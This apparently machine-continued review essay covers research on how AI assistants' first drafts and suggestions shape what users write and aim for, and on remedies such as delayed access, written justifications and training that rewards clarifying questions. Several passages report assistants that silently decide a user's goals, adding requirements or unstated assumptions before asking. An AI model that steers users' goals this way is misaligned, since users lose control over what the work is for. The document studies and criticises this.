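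To see whether ideas spread from the suggestions to the essays, the researchers sorted both into 20 topics. "Addiction and distraction" made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text by people who used it. About half of that text was in the writers' own words. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that a writer would cover it by 3.97, and the odds that they would cover it in text they composed themselves by 1.65.

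These odds ratios overstate the assistant's influence because it continued whatever a person had already typed. Someone who began a sentence about loneliness would get a suggestion about loneliness, and the two would match even if the writer didn't use the suggestion. Comparing the groups avoids this problem, because people didn't choose their assistant. Those with the favorable one wrote more about worldwide connections than people who wrote alone, and those with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness. So the assistants changed what people wrote about, but the exact size of the effect on the sentences people wrote themselves is uncertain.

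The researchers deliberately chose an extreme case. The model was already old at the time, its suggestions favored one side, and they appeared every time people stopped to think. An ordinary assistant that waits for a request will interrupt less. But the 19 writers had usually begun to form an opinion before the first suggestion arrived, unlike the garden volunteer, who received a whole poster before she had begun to do so.

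### Splitting a goal into requirements

People can only report the influences they noticed. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, developed a method called CoTrace that looks for influence in the conversation itself. It represents a goal as a pair:

goal = (outcome, requirements)

The outcome is what the user and the AI are trying to produce, such as a one-day itinerary for Manhattan. One of its requirements might be "include a rest stop after lunch".

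Language models carry out the analysis in four stages. They break each message into small actions, such as asking, suggesting or drafting, and label each action as shaping the goal, executing it or neither. They list the requirements and record who created, revised or deleted each one. They then look for other actions that influenced a requirement and score the influence from 1 to 5, with 4 and 5 for direct influence and lower scores for indirect influence. Finally, they add up the scores:

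contribution to a requirement = sum of the influence scores of one party's actions in one role

Suppose the volunteer sees the open-day poster and types "Make the date readable from across the street". Her message creates a requirement, so she gets 5 points for shaping. The draft gave her the idea without stating it, which might be worth 2 points of indirect influence. But drafting a poster on request counts as execution, so those 2 points go into the AI's execution total, and its share of the shaping is 0 out of 5.

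One author checked samples of the results by hand and found over 90% of the goals, requirements and influence labels valid. The exact shares still depend on which model does the labeling. GPT-5.2, which the researchers used, traced 37% of requirements to something the assistant had written. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, traced 77% to the assistant, but it also split requirements too finely. Larger models' results were much closer to GPT-5.2's, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single percentage.

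### Users set the direction

Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations with chatbots about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The AI models contributed 11% to 26% of the goal-shaping, depending on the task, and did 96% to 99% of the execution.

Models rarely set the overall outcome, but they had more influence on its parts and the most influence on individual requirements. They were also more active in programming and data analysis than in writing and planning. In data analysis, they eventually introduced more requirements than users did. Many of these concerned technical details that users seldom mention, such as checks that a program works correctly.

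This is the best evidence so far against the idea that AI usually takes over people's goals. If a programmer asks for a tool to sort invoices and the AI adds a requirement to handle missing dates, her purpose is still the same. She may well have wanted that requirement if she had thought of it.

But the 11% to 26% probably leaves out much of drafts' influence, because CoTrace counts drafting as execution. The sample matters too, because Kim and colleagues looked for sustained collaboration, and the conversations seem to have run from 10 to 60 messages. Someone who asks for a poster, corrects the date and leaves would not be included, although she is the person most likely to have accepted the draft's goal without thinking about it.

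How much the assistant decides also depends on how much the user says. Kim and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model played the user and another the assistant. The assistant normally introduced 31% of the requirements, but it introduced 70% when the simulated user was vague and revealed preferences only gradually. Real people may respond differently, but the result suggests that someone who types "a poster for our community garden" leaves far more to the AI than the average user in the logs.

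In simulations like these, the assistant fully carried out 35% of its own requirements in the same turn it introduced them. The user would first see such a requirement as finished work, and would have to ask for a change to object to it. The number of requirements in a session had almost no correlation with the quality of the output (−0.002).

### Reacting to a finished piece of work

Users can also add requirements themselves because of something the AI did. Kim and colleagues found that such requirements became steadily more common as conversations went on. To see how this happens, they classified 30 randomly chosen user requirements by hand.

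| What led the user to add the requirement | Number |
|---|---|
| The AI delivered a piece of work | 11 |
| The AI provided context or information | 6 |
| The AI laid out a plan | 1 |
| The AI invited the user to continue | 3 |
| A broad goal or implied preference became explicit | 4 |
| Unclear | 5 |

The first three rows make up 60% of the sample and are what Kim and colleagues call artifact-triggered elaboration, where the AI produced something and the user responded with a requirement the AI had not stated. With only 30 cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. The table also shows how the AI influenced users, not how often.

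This pattern fits both sides of the argument about early drafts. If the volunteer responds to the sunflower poster with "Add a way to sign up for watering", the draft has helped her discover a requirement, much as a sketch does for a designer. If she writes "Make the sunflowers bigger", she is improving a poster for an event she never decided to promote. CoTrace would count both as reactions to a delivered draft. Researchers could separate them by recording whether each new requirement concerns the purpose of the work or only the details of the draft. If nearly all concern details, that would support the claim that drafts cause fixation, although users who were happy with the purpose would also have no reason to mention it.

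The logs show users reacting to drafts, but not whether a draft revealed a purpose the user already had or gave her a new one. They also contain no test of whether she would endorse the result on reflection.

### Chats and agents

Kim and colleagues compared the chatbot logs with logs of people working with AI agents and found that the agents set fewer of the goals than the chatbots did, even though agents can use tools and carry out several steps by themselves.

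| Task | Requirements from the AI in chats | Requirements from the AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | 33% | 5% |
| Data analysis | 47% | 6% |
| Planning | 38% | 18% |

The two sets of logs come from different people, models and tasks, so this comparison alone can't show that agents cause the difference. The researchers therefore ran 288 simulated sessions that differed only in whether the assistant had to send a message before using a tool. The assistant contributed directly to 42.9% of the requirements with this rule and 24.5% without it. An assistant that has to write first will often propose a plan, whereas the agents mostly wrote afterwards to report what they had done.

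The lower figures for agents don't necessarily mean that users kept more control, because CoTrace only counts goals that somebody states. Its instructions exclude the content of a finished document, the methods behind it and one-off decisions. If an agent silently decides that a garden poster should advertise an open day, that decision appears in the poster but not in the list of requirements. If an assistant announces the same decision, CoTrace credits it to the assistant, even though the user then has a chance to object. The agents may have made as many decisions as the chatbots but announced fewer of them. This matters for first drafts because an assistant that drafts immediately also makes decisions before explaining them.

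### What users noticed afterwards

Kim and colleagues then asked whether people know how much an AI has contributed. Ten frequent AI users planned a day out for visiting parents with a chatbot. They rated their own contribution and the chatbot's on a five-point scale, looked through CoTrace's analysis of their conversation and rated both again.

| Average change in rating | User | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
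| Shaping the goal | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| Executing the goal | −1.8 | +0.5 |

The largest change was in how much people thought they had done to execute the goal. The questionnaire described executing the goal as "determining where to go or not to go", which many people would call a decision about the plan itself. Participants apparently realized they had chosen fewer of the stops than they had thought.

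Participants didn't conclude that the chatbot had set their constraints and preferences, and on average they gave themselves slightly more credit for these than before. Individual ratings of the chatbot's part in shaping the goal changed by an average of 1.6 points, but the increases and decreases partly cancelled out. By CoTrace's measure, some participants had overestimated the chatbot's part and others had underestimated it.

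Nine of the ten participants said the analysis had helped them notice something new. One agreed with the final plan but added, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". Accepting the plan after learning more about how it came about is closer to endorsement than simply keeping a draft, but this person had no alternative plan to compare it with. Another participant objected that CoTrace left out the mental work of choosing between the chatbot's options. The objection is fair, because a person can reject nine restaurants without typing anything about them.

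Ten people is a small sample, and the scores on the screen may have influenced their second ratings. The task also listed what the parents liked, including famous landmarks, a relaxed pace and places to sit down. Participants could add preferences of their own, but they had much less of the goal to work out than someone who starts with a vague wish.

The same people also planned a different trip with another participant. Indirect influence made up 25% of influential utterances in the conversations with the chatbot and 15% in those between people. Several participants said that their human partner had questioned suggestions or asked for clarification, which led one participant to reconsider the original goal. Other partners contributed little or went off topic, so a human partner doesn't always help. But when a person disagrees openly, it is easier to notice that the goal is in dispute.

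### Goals that nobody voiced

A log begins with the first message, so it can't show what the user wanted before that. If the volunteer had meant to recruit helpers but forgot about it when the open-day poster appeared, her log would look the same as if she had always wanted to promote the open day. By design, CoTrace does not infer unstated intentions, which keeps its results checkable but means it can't detect the kind of goal narrowing that matters most here.

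The AI also leaves many of its own assumptions unstated. *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (2026) describes how people make websites by telling an AI what they want. Their first request is often abstract, so the model makes assumptions about the layout, colors and content. The user then compares a concrete website with a vague picture in her head. She can see that a color is wrong, but nothing on the page shows her that a purpose is missing.

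Interviews can uncover some unstated goals, as they did for the writer who had planned to praise social media, but they work less well for goals that people have forgotten. Recording people's aims before they start would help here too, because researchers could check which of those aims ever come up in the conversation.

### Product teams that build by prompting

Interviews give some idea of whether early drafts also lead professionals to commit early. *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 designers, engineers, managers and others who build software prototypes by describing them to an AI (vibe coding). One interviewee said that a decent result "feels good enough to move on", which can make people skip the harder exploration that leads to more original work. Another could spend a whole day on small changes and still be unhappy.

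Li and colleagues see a tension between "intending the right design" and "designing the right intention". A team can get very fast at producing what it asks for without spending more time considering whether to ask for it. They also write that AI output can reshape a project's initial goals. They base this on their interpretation of the interviews, not on a count of projects in which it happened.

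To protect their goals, one interviewee always set aside time to brainstorm alone, and others sketched, defined goals and collected references before generating anything. Many felt the work was theirs because they had defined the problem, even if the AI wrote most of the code. But the interviewee who had warned about stopping too soon felt little connection to a draft that needed only approval.

Students at a one-day programming event in Brazil also showed some signs of committing early to an idea. *Can you feel the vibes?* (Gama, Calegario and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 27 of the 31 participants, who had worked in nine teams. About 40% agreed that they had generated and reworked only one idea. Yet 15 of the 27 said people had mainly driven the creative process, nine called it balanced, and only three said the AI had contributed a lot with little human involvement.

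Gama and colleagues conclude that AI encouraged teams to settle too early, but they had no teams without AI to compare. The schedule would have encouraged this too, because teams had about an hour to submit an idea before they started building. Some teams also had so few credits for the AI tools that they saved them for one carefully written prompt. They had little room to start again, whereas most people who ask a chatbot for a poster can easily do so.

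A quick prototype can also lead people to question a goal. In *Faster than the Team, Faster than the Customer* (2026), product owners, who decide what a software team should build, describe using AI to make simple clickable screens while talking with customers. They use the screens to test whether a way of working is feasible and whether all the necessary data exists. The customer has her own aims and can point out if the prototype doesn't serve them. The garden volunteer could get a similar benefit by showing the poster to the committee before she starts correcting it.

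The most direct observations of early commitment come from Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the UI of GenUI*. They asked 24 designers and product managers from 15 teams at one company to develop ideas for two new apps, using a different AI tool for 20 minutes on each. One tool, a version of Google's Stitch, turned an open request into a single polished design. The other, a research prototype called MindSpan, began with questions about the user, the goal and the tasks, offered a range of design choices and then produced rough sketches.

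Screen recordings showed that nobody using Stitch started over with a new prompt to try a different design. People mostly adjusted details such as fonts, colors and layout. In interviews afterwards, one designer said the tool had "framed my mindset into focusing on visual refinement". Another knew that the flow and the information on the screens mattered more at this stage. Both had noticed the problem, at least in hindsight, but it still affected how they spent their time.

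People may have stayed with the first design for reasons other than attachment to it. Three people asked Stitch for larger changes, such as a map view, and it either made no change or produced nothing relevant. With a 20-minute limit, others may have sensibly decided to improve what they had. A tool that handles large changes better might make people less likely to stay with the first design.

Ten participants said MindSpan challenged their assumptions by having them explore alternatives first. They also rated MindSpan higher than Stitch for helping them consider ideas they would not have thought of alone (a median of 5.5 out of 7, against 4). The two tools differed in their questions, order of work and level of polish, so Chen and colleagues can't say which of these led to the results.

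Even so, 19 of the 24 preferred to begin with an open request, and many found polished designs more useful for their work. Ten had trouble with MindSpan's opening questions or didn't feel ready for them. One product manager did not want to think about users and tasks "before visualizing something". People like this use an early draft to find out what they want, and they may answer hastily if a form asks for their goals first.

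## Experiments that change when and how AI output appears

If an early AI draft interferes with people's own ideas, the simplest remedy is to withhold it until they have had some. Researchers have tested this, as well as showing people something less complete than a finished draft and requiring them to give a reason before accepting the AI's output.

### Thinking before using AI

Qin and colleagues asked 60 people to think of reasons supporting a health claim, such as that urine can make a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use GPT-4 from the start. The other half had to write at least three ideas of their own before they could open it.

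The ideas of people who had GPT-4 from the start overlapped more with its suggestions than the ideas of people who got it later, with average scores of 0.90 and 0.65 (d = 0.75, p = 0.006). Part of this difference follows from the design. The late group couldn't copy suggestions before seeing them, so the ideas they wrote alone were bound to lower their average. For example, if a writer in this group wrote three ideas alone that scored 0.40 and three with GPT-4 that scored 0.90, her average would be 0.65, even if she relied on GPT-4 as heavily as anyone else once she had it.

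The score itself may also exaggerate the difference. For each of a writer's ideas, it combines the similarities s to all n suggestions she received:

score = √(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

This makes the score rise with the number of suggestions. GPT-4 returned four suggestions for each standard prompt, so an idea with a similarity of 0.3 to every suggestion would score 0.60 after one request and 0.85 after two. People who had the AI throughout probably made more requests, which would raise their scores even if they copied no more than others. A fairer test would include only ideas that people added after opening the AI.

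The late group had more ideas, averaging 5.6 against 3.9, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.063). The range of each person's ideas did not differ reliably between the groups (p = 0.19), and the estimated range was slightly wider for people who had used AI from the start. So the experiment gives some evidence that waiting reduces copying, but no evidence that it makes people explore more widely.

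Waiting had a clearer effect on how people felt about the work. On seven-point scales, the late group rated their autonomy at 4.4 and their ownership of the ideas at 5.0, while the early group rated them at 3.4 and 4.0. The early group also became less confident in their own creativity during the task. One of them said the AI's speed "devalues the time that goes into my own thought process". The late group took only slightly longer, at about 12 minutes compared with about 9½ for the early group.

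People who have an idea before using AI may not keep it. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) compared people's initial ideas with the versions they had after refining them with an AI. The ideas became less varied when the AI made suggestions or led the conversation, but not when it asked questions. The analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating. Still, it suggests that the garden volunteer would benefit more from checking the poster against a note of their aims than from just writing the note.

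Qin's late group both waited and did some work of their own, and either could explain the results. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) is designed to separate the two. Some participants write an essay without AI, and some have it from the beginning. A third group can open it only after contributing enough themselves. Each person in a fourth group is matched with someone in the third and gets the AI at the same time as that person, regardless of how much he or she has written. The third group should do better than the fourth if people's own thinking is what helps, and about equally well if the wait is enough.

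### Before or after a team makes its choice

A larger experiment seems to support the opposite advice. In *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 148 teams of three students invented products that combined two everyday things, such as a refrigerator and a calendar. Teams spent 15 minutes collecting ideas, 15 minutes choosing and developing the best ones, and 10 minutes on final checks. They had access to the same AI model but at different stages, and four experts rated the products without knowing which teams had used it.

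| AI access | Ideas before choosing | Submitted text that existed before choosing | Products submitted | Creativity (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 22% | 2.1 | 4.39 |
| While collecting ideas | 19.8 | 71% | 2.9 | 4.88 |
| While choosing | 3.8 | 5% | 3.6 | 4.52 |
| Throughout | 12.5 | 32% | 2.5 | 4.87 |

Teams that had AI while collecting ideas got higher ratings than teams that had it while choosing among them (g = 0.62, p = 0.018). Teams that had AI while choosing did not do detectably better than teams with no AI.

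Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to selection. Teams with early access had about 20 ideas to compare and discarded most of them. Teams that got the AI later had about four ideas when it was time to choose, and they mostly abandoned these and began searching again. They used 29% of their requests at this stage to ask for new options, compared with 11% for teams that had the AI throughout. Only the member who asked could see the AI's answer, and 9.6% of the late suggestions reached the final document without appearing in the team's chat, compared with 3.9% of the early ones.

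This is fairly strong evidence, since Huang and colleagues assigned the schedules at random and registered their analysis in advance. But the experts agreed only modestly with each other, and the difference between early and late access is no longer significant under the strictest corrections for multiple comparisons. The AI also had instructions to supply as many ideas as possible while teams were collecting them, but to help refine and screen them afterwards, so the late teams were asking for new ideas from an assistant set up for a different task.

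The two timing experiments don't contradict each other, because their late groups got AI at different stages. Qin's late group waited a few minutes but still got it before settling on a final list, while Huang's late teams got it when they were already choosing among ideas. No team in Huang's experiment started without AI and then used it to collect more ideas. That schedule might preserve people's own ideas and still give them plenty to choose from, but it needs to be tested separately.

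Early access did seem to displace some of the teams' own thinking. The number of ideas in their notes that did not come from the AI fell from 3.9 to 1.3. This fits Ru's suggestion that AI can add possibilities while making people less likely to develop their own. However, the count treats any idea that matches the AI's output as the AI's, even if the team would have thought of it anyway. Perttula and Liikkanen found the same problem in experiments with example designs, and it is worse when the AI lists many ideas.

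Teams that had AI throughout did as well as those that had it only at the start, so taking it away later brought no benefit. In a fifth group, a warning under every response reduced the share of sentences closely matching the AI's from 65% to 47%, with no detectable change in the ratings.

A first draft comes early, but it doesn't provide the two things that seem to have helped these teams, about 20 ideas and 15 minutes set aside to choose among them. The garden volunteer gets one poster, and nothing prompts her to compare it with another.

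### Coaching and hints

An assistant could also help people think without giving them an answer. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2024) found that this can have worse effects than giving an answer, even though it sounds safer.

In the first experiment, 460 people had two minutes per object to think of creative uses for things such as a tire or a shoe. For three objects, some saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, some saw seven strategies for finding ideas, and some had no help. After a one-minute computer game, everyone did the task once more without AI.

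While the strategies were on the screen, people who saw them produced fewer ideas than people with no help, and each person's ideas were more alike. In the final round, each person's ideas were still more alike than in the unaided group (p = 0.017) and were also less original (p = 0.009). People who had seen finished ideas did not differ reliably from the unaided group on either measure.

The second experiment used word puzzles in which people look for one word that combines with three clues, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". People given GPT-4o's answers did best while they had them, and about as well as the unaided group afterwards. Those coached with words associated with each clue later solved 10.6 percentage points fewer puzzles than the unaided group (95% interval 2.7 to 18.6). Their opinion of their own creativity also fell more than twice as much.

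A strategy can therefore cause fixation too. Someone who has just learned to think of uses for an object by combining it with another may keep doing so, as Luchins's volunteers kept using the same method on water-jug problems. If many people learn the same strategies, their ideas may also become more similar. In the final round, the ideas of different people in the strategy group were more alike.

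But these results are weaker evidence about good coaching than they seem. The "coach" was a fixed block of text that took longer to read than a list of answers, which matters in a two-minute task. It couldn't respond to what people wrote, and the extra reading may have tired them before the last round. Kumar and colleagues also tested people only minutes after the help ended. The lists of ideas weren't much like first drafts either. People could ignore them and often did, submitting about five ideas per round after seeing seven, even though the AI's ideas scored higher for originality than their own.

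Hints given on request may be less of a burden than unprompted ones. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, developed an assistant to help teams list the possible benefits and harms of an AI product and ways to prevent the harms. They began with five workshops for 28 people. An early version of the assistant posted ideas every five to seven minutes, which participants found intrusive and even "patronising". The final version gave hints when a team asked for them, sorted ideas into groups and looked up real incidents.

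Govers and colleagues then ran ten workshops with another 54 people. Teams that used the assistant to assess a chatbot companion listed 242 items, while teams without it listed 163. Raters judged the items from teams with AI to be better in most respects but no more unique, and only the benefits were slightly more novel. For software that helps allocate kidneys for transplant, teams with AI listed 138 items and teams without it listed 98, with little difference in quality. The risks that teams came up with themselves more often concerned whole systems and long-term effects, while the AI's mostly concerned what the model could or couldn't do.

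These comparisons rest on very few teams, three with AI and three without for the chatbot, and two of each for the kidney software. A single talkative team could change the totals a lot. The experiment also compared having the assistant with having no AI, rather than comparing hints with finished solutions, so it can't show that hints cause less fixation. The evidence for hints comes from what participants said they wanted. One said nobody on the team wanted to use the AI "until we'd come up with our own ideas first". Teams mostly turned to it when stuck or short of time, and another participant noticed that people under time pressure became "less critical of what the tool said".

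### Rough outlines in place of finished pictures

In *Inkspire* (Lin, Kittur and colleagues, 2025), designers at a car company said AI pictures looked "too complete" to build on, and felt they could only use a picture or throw it away. The researchers therefore built a tool that turns each AI design back into a faint outline and places it under the user's drawing. Each new pen stroke produces a new picture and outline. The tool also suggests comparisons from nature, architecture and fashion, such as a tortoise for a "protective" car.

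Twelve people, half of them professional designers, designed a serene lamp and a fluid chair, using Inkspire for one and a more ordinary sketch-to-picture tool for the other.

| Measure | Ordinary tool | Inkspire |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated exploration (1–7) | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| Self-rated inspiration (1–7) | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| Similarity between a user's prompts | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Pen strokes | 60 | 17 |

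One participant's prompts show the difference. With the ordinary tool, they asked for a "serenity lamp" and then kept adding details such as clear glass and a black base. With Inkspire, they tried "silk", "river" and "waterfall" for the chair.

However, those words came from the tool's suggested comparisons, not from the outlines. Inkspire changed the prompts, the level of detail and the speed of the pictures at once, so the study can't show that rough images reduce fixation. It also didn't measure how many features of an AI picture people repeated. An outline under the canvas might encourage copying, because it makes it easy to trace the last design. One participant liked the outline because it "gave me a direction for what to adjust", which could describe useful feedback or a reason to keep working on the same chair.

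Showing AI designs in low detail is still reasonable to try, because polished pictures were one suspected cause of copying in the avatar experiment. Researchers could easily test this properly by showing everyone the same AI designs, half as finished pictures and half as outlines, and counting the features that people repeat.

### Several options and several critics

If seeing one draft makes people stay close to one solution, an assistant could show them several ideas. *Exploration vs. Fixation* (2025) describes HAICo, a tool that presents different ideas on short cards. Participants examined significantly more distinct ideas with it than with ChatGPT. Thirteen said the cards helped them get started, and nine were surprised by the ideas from other fields. One participant said that at the beginning "you may not know what you really want".

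A tool that displays many ideas will lead people to examine more of them. Examining more ideas is worthwhile, but it doesn't show that people had more ideas of their own or chose a better one. The displayed ideas also have to differ from one another. HAICo prompted its model to make loose associations, which produced more varied ideas than prompts without that instruction.

AI critics could reveal a missing purpose that a set of similar options would not. In *What Makes an Initial Reaction Ready for Discussion?*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a tool in which three AI characters respond to a person's opinion. An Interviewer asks a question, a Mentor helps organize the argument and an Opponent challenges it. Six people from a student developer community tried both this tool and an ordinary assistant.

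In one task, participants considered whether the community should keep growing or become smaller so that members could get to know each other again. One participant found it useful when the AI asked whether the number of members was really the problem, or whether there was a more specific cause. A question like this could remind the volunteer why she needed a poster. At least three participants valued moments when an AI character interrupted how they saw the issue.

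But three participants found it hard to deal with separate replies. One said it was like "having to talk to three people at once", and another felt "publicly judged" when discussing a personal topic. The Opponent sometimes argued against points people had already moved on from. In the nine sessions with ratings, participants' confidence in their opinions rose by an average of 17 points out of 100. This average combines both versions of the tool, and a person can become more confident in a bad idea. The pilot can help decide what to build next, but it can't show whether critics work better than one assistant, because it had only six participants and used different topics for the two versions.

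### Giving a reason in writing

The best-tested way to slow down acceptance of AI suggestions comes from a university data science course. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had students write a short research proposal, then gave each of them eight suggestions from GPT-4.1. Four were sound, and the other four had deliberate faults: an invented theory, an irrelevant data source, a misinterpretation of possible results and a structure that didn't suit a proposal.

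Of the 129 students in the main comparison, 65 accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click. The other 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

| Outcome | Click only | With a written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time for students who rejected at least one | 2.0 minutes | 4.9 minutes |

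Students who gave reasons accepted far fewer flawed suggestions but no fewer sound ones, so they had not simply become suspicious of everything. The difference appeared for all four faults. Having to click on each suggestion separately did not help by itself. In a third group, which could accept the whole list at once, 32% accepted all eight suggestions, almost the same share as among students who had to click on each one.

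The extra three minutes may be part of the explanation, because having to write makes students spend longer with each suggestion. Being asked for a reason might also make students suspect that something is wrong. Tao and colleagues suggest testing these possibilities with a group that writes something equally long but doesn't evaluate the suggestions.

Many of the reasons were weak. Students accepted flawed suggestions because they were "worth adding" or "reasonable", and some pasted the same phrase several times. Only 14 students questioned whether the invented theory was true. Another 18 rejected it solely because it was irrelevant or didn't support their argument. That was the right decision, but the same reasoning would not have protected them from an invented theory that fit their argument. People who already know a subject are better able to notice such faults, so this remedy may be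 least useful to beginners, who need it most.

Half the suggestions were bad, a much higher share than students would normally see, and Tao and colleagues did not check whether the revised proposals were better. The 24-point drop is therefore good evidence that written reasons can change decisions, but it is not an estimate of how much they would improve ordinary work.

The method also requires a suggestion to judge. The open-day poster assumes, without stating it, that the volunteer should advertise the open day instead of looking for helpers, so she has nothing to reject. An assistant would first have to list the assumptions behind its draft. She could then explain why she wanted to keep each one, and might decide that "because we hold one every June" is a poor reason. None of these experiments tested having the assistant list its assumptions first.

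### Proposals for comparing goals

Most of these remedies help people find ideas or judge suggestions for a task that someone else has set. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) propose a procedure called "branch and compare goals" for reconsidering the task itself.

The assistant starts from the current goal and creates separate branches for some alternatives. It makes a prototype or simulation for each, so that people can compare the consequences of pursuing them. People record why they kept or changed the goal, and the main project changes only after someone with the authority approves. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a community explores the effects of prioritizing energy production or land preservation before deciding what to invest in.

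For the garden, the assistant might draft two rough posters, one for the open day and one for recruiting, with a note on what each is meant to achieve. This resembles the informed comparison that would show whether the volunteer endorses a changed goal. The volunteer can also go back easily, because neither poster has become the official one.

Zhu and colleagues worked through hypothetical cases and have not tested the procedure with users. They expect it to take time and delay decisions, and say that asking people directly is easier when their goals are clear. They also warn that the choice and presentation of alternatives can steer people, so people should be able to reject them all. Even then, if the assistant offers an open day, a harvest sale and a summer fair, the volunteer could reject all three and still not think of the helpers.

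Huang and colleagues propose that once a team has chosen its ideas, it should add a new one from the AI only after comparing it with those it already has. The proposal is untested, but their model predicts that it would recover some of the quality lost through late access, while leaving less time to develop the chosen ideas. It would protect a goal only if the team compared what the ideas were for as well as how good they looked.

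Researchers could test branching by asking people to write down an aim before they see any AI output. They could then check how often the AI's alternatives include that aim, and whether people return to it more often than they do after seeing a single draft.

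## Why AI assistants draft before they ask

The simplest way for an assistant to find out what the garden volunteer's poster is for would be to ask her, but most assistants would just make the poster. They do this partly because of how companies train them. Drafting first is also sometimes the right choice, because a good guess saves the user the time of answering a question.

### How often assistants ask

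Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten language models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which had more than one reasonable meaning. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. The models typically answered more than 95% of the questions. The Claude 3.5 models asked for clarification most often, but on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. The models asked even less when they were also given relevant Wikipedia passages.

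Su and Cardie also asked the models whether each question was ambiguous. Most correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions, so Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognize ambiguity without showing it. This probably overstates how well the models recognize ambiguity, because several also called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous. The prompt also asked for a direct answer, which presumably discouraged questions. A reply that listed several possible meanings would presumably have counted as an answer, so the figures don't show how often models offered alternatives.

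Those models are now old. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), an evaluation from November, tested five models on questions with the subject's name removed, like asking when the bridge opened without saying which bridge. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer 34% of the time and answered the rest. This rate varied little between models. In the 469 cases where a model answered both the full question and the incomplete one, it got only the full version right 97 times and only the incomplete version right 20 times.

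A third is much more than 5%, but a missing name is easier to notice than a second meaning. A request for "a poster for our community garden" includes everything an assistant needs to produce a poster, so assistants may well ask about it less often than these figures suggest.

Some models also ask too much. In *LHAW* (2026), AI agents worked on long tasks with some details missing and could ask a simulated user questions, which a language model judged. GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Google's Gemini models asked too little in 31%. Across all models, agents asked too little in 26% of trials, and in 48% of those where the task failed. Better questions might have prevented some of the failures, although difficult tasks could also lead to both poor questions and failure.

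### From one sentence to a finished website

Website-building tools are an example of assistants that don't ask first. For *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, a researcher spent a week building websites with six popular tools and recorded how each one responded to a request.

| Tool | Before the website | After the website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Canvas | Nothing | One-line overview |
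| Gemini Canvas | One-line plan | One-line overview |
| Claude Artifacts | One-line plan | Longer description |
| Lovable | Longer plan | Longer description |
| v0 | Nothing | Longer description |
| Replit | Longer plan, with a request for details if the prompt is too short | Longer description |

Replit was the only tool that asked for more information, and it did so when the prompt was short. Length is a poor guide to whether a prompt is complete, since the volunteer could write 200 words about sunflowers and shades of green without mentioning what the garden needs. Four of the tools showed a plan first, but users had little chance to respond before the website appeared.

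When people design a website without AI, they usually decide what it should contain before they build it, so someone can object to the plan first. These AI tools decide and build in one step. The paper gives the example of a café in São Paulo, whose website a tool might give the plain layout and muted colors of a fashionable Western coffee shop. It proposes that the tool first show the owner several contrasting styles, including some based on local architecture, and ask which one suits the café.

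The paper calls this "productive friction" but doesn't test whether it works. Its walkthroughs are good evidence of how these tools behaved at the time, though companies change them often. Its broader claim, that people become fixated on the first website they see, is less well supported, because 50 of the 63 sources in the review behind it are blog posts, forum discussions and similar material.

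### Training on single replies

Companies train assistants partly on human ratings. People compare possible replies to a request, another model learns to predict their judgments, and the assistant learns to produce replies with high predicted ratings. If people rate only the next reply and not the rest of the conversation, a clarifying question is at a disadvantage. When the request is for a poster, for example, the rater compares a finished poster with a question and never sees the better poster that might have followed the question.

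In an example from *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a simulated user wanted a program to split a text file into words. One reply supplied a program immediately, but it also converted everything to lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. Another reply asked about these choices first. A reward for immediate helpfulness favored the first reply. The simulated user then had to correct that program, and the final version still didn't work properly. The conversation that began with questions ended with a correct program.

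Wu and colleagues used this example to illustrate their argument, but they also tested the argument. They trained versions of a model to help write documents, some with rewards for the current reply alone and others with rewards that also took into account up to three further exchanges. The second group generally wrote better documents and had shorter, more interactive conversations. This is reasonable evidence that single-reply rewards make assistants worse at working with people over several turns, but it doesn't show how much of commercial assistants' behavior comes from such rewards. Su and Cardie also blame single-reply rewards, but their study didn't vary the models' training.

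### Rewarding the whole conversation

CollabLLM is the method that Wu and colleagues used to make a model look ahead. During training, another language model plays the user and continues the conversation after each possible reply. The reply then gets credit for how those conversations turn out:

reward for a reply = average reward of the simulated conversations that follow it

reward for a conversation = task success − length penalty + engagement score

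The length penalty lowers the reward for long conversations, and a language model assigns the engagement score. Under this rule, a question can receive a high reward if it leads to a better result later.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. They compared one of the resulting versions with the original model, which they tested both with and without instructions to ask more questions.

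| Simulated task | Original | Told to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a document (similarity to the intended text) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming (programs that pass the tests) | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics (correct solutions) | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

CollabLLM's average relative improvement over the version told to ask was 18.5%. In absolute terms, it solved four more mathematics problems in every hundred, for example. Judges also rated its conversations 46% more interactive, which is less impressive because its training rewarded interactivity.

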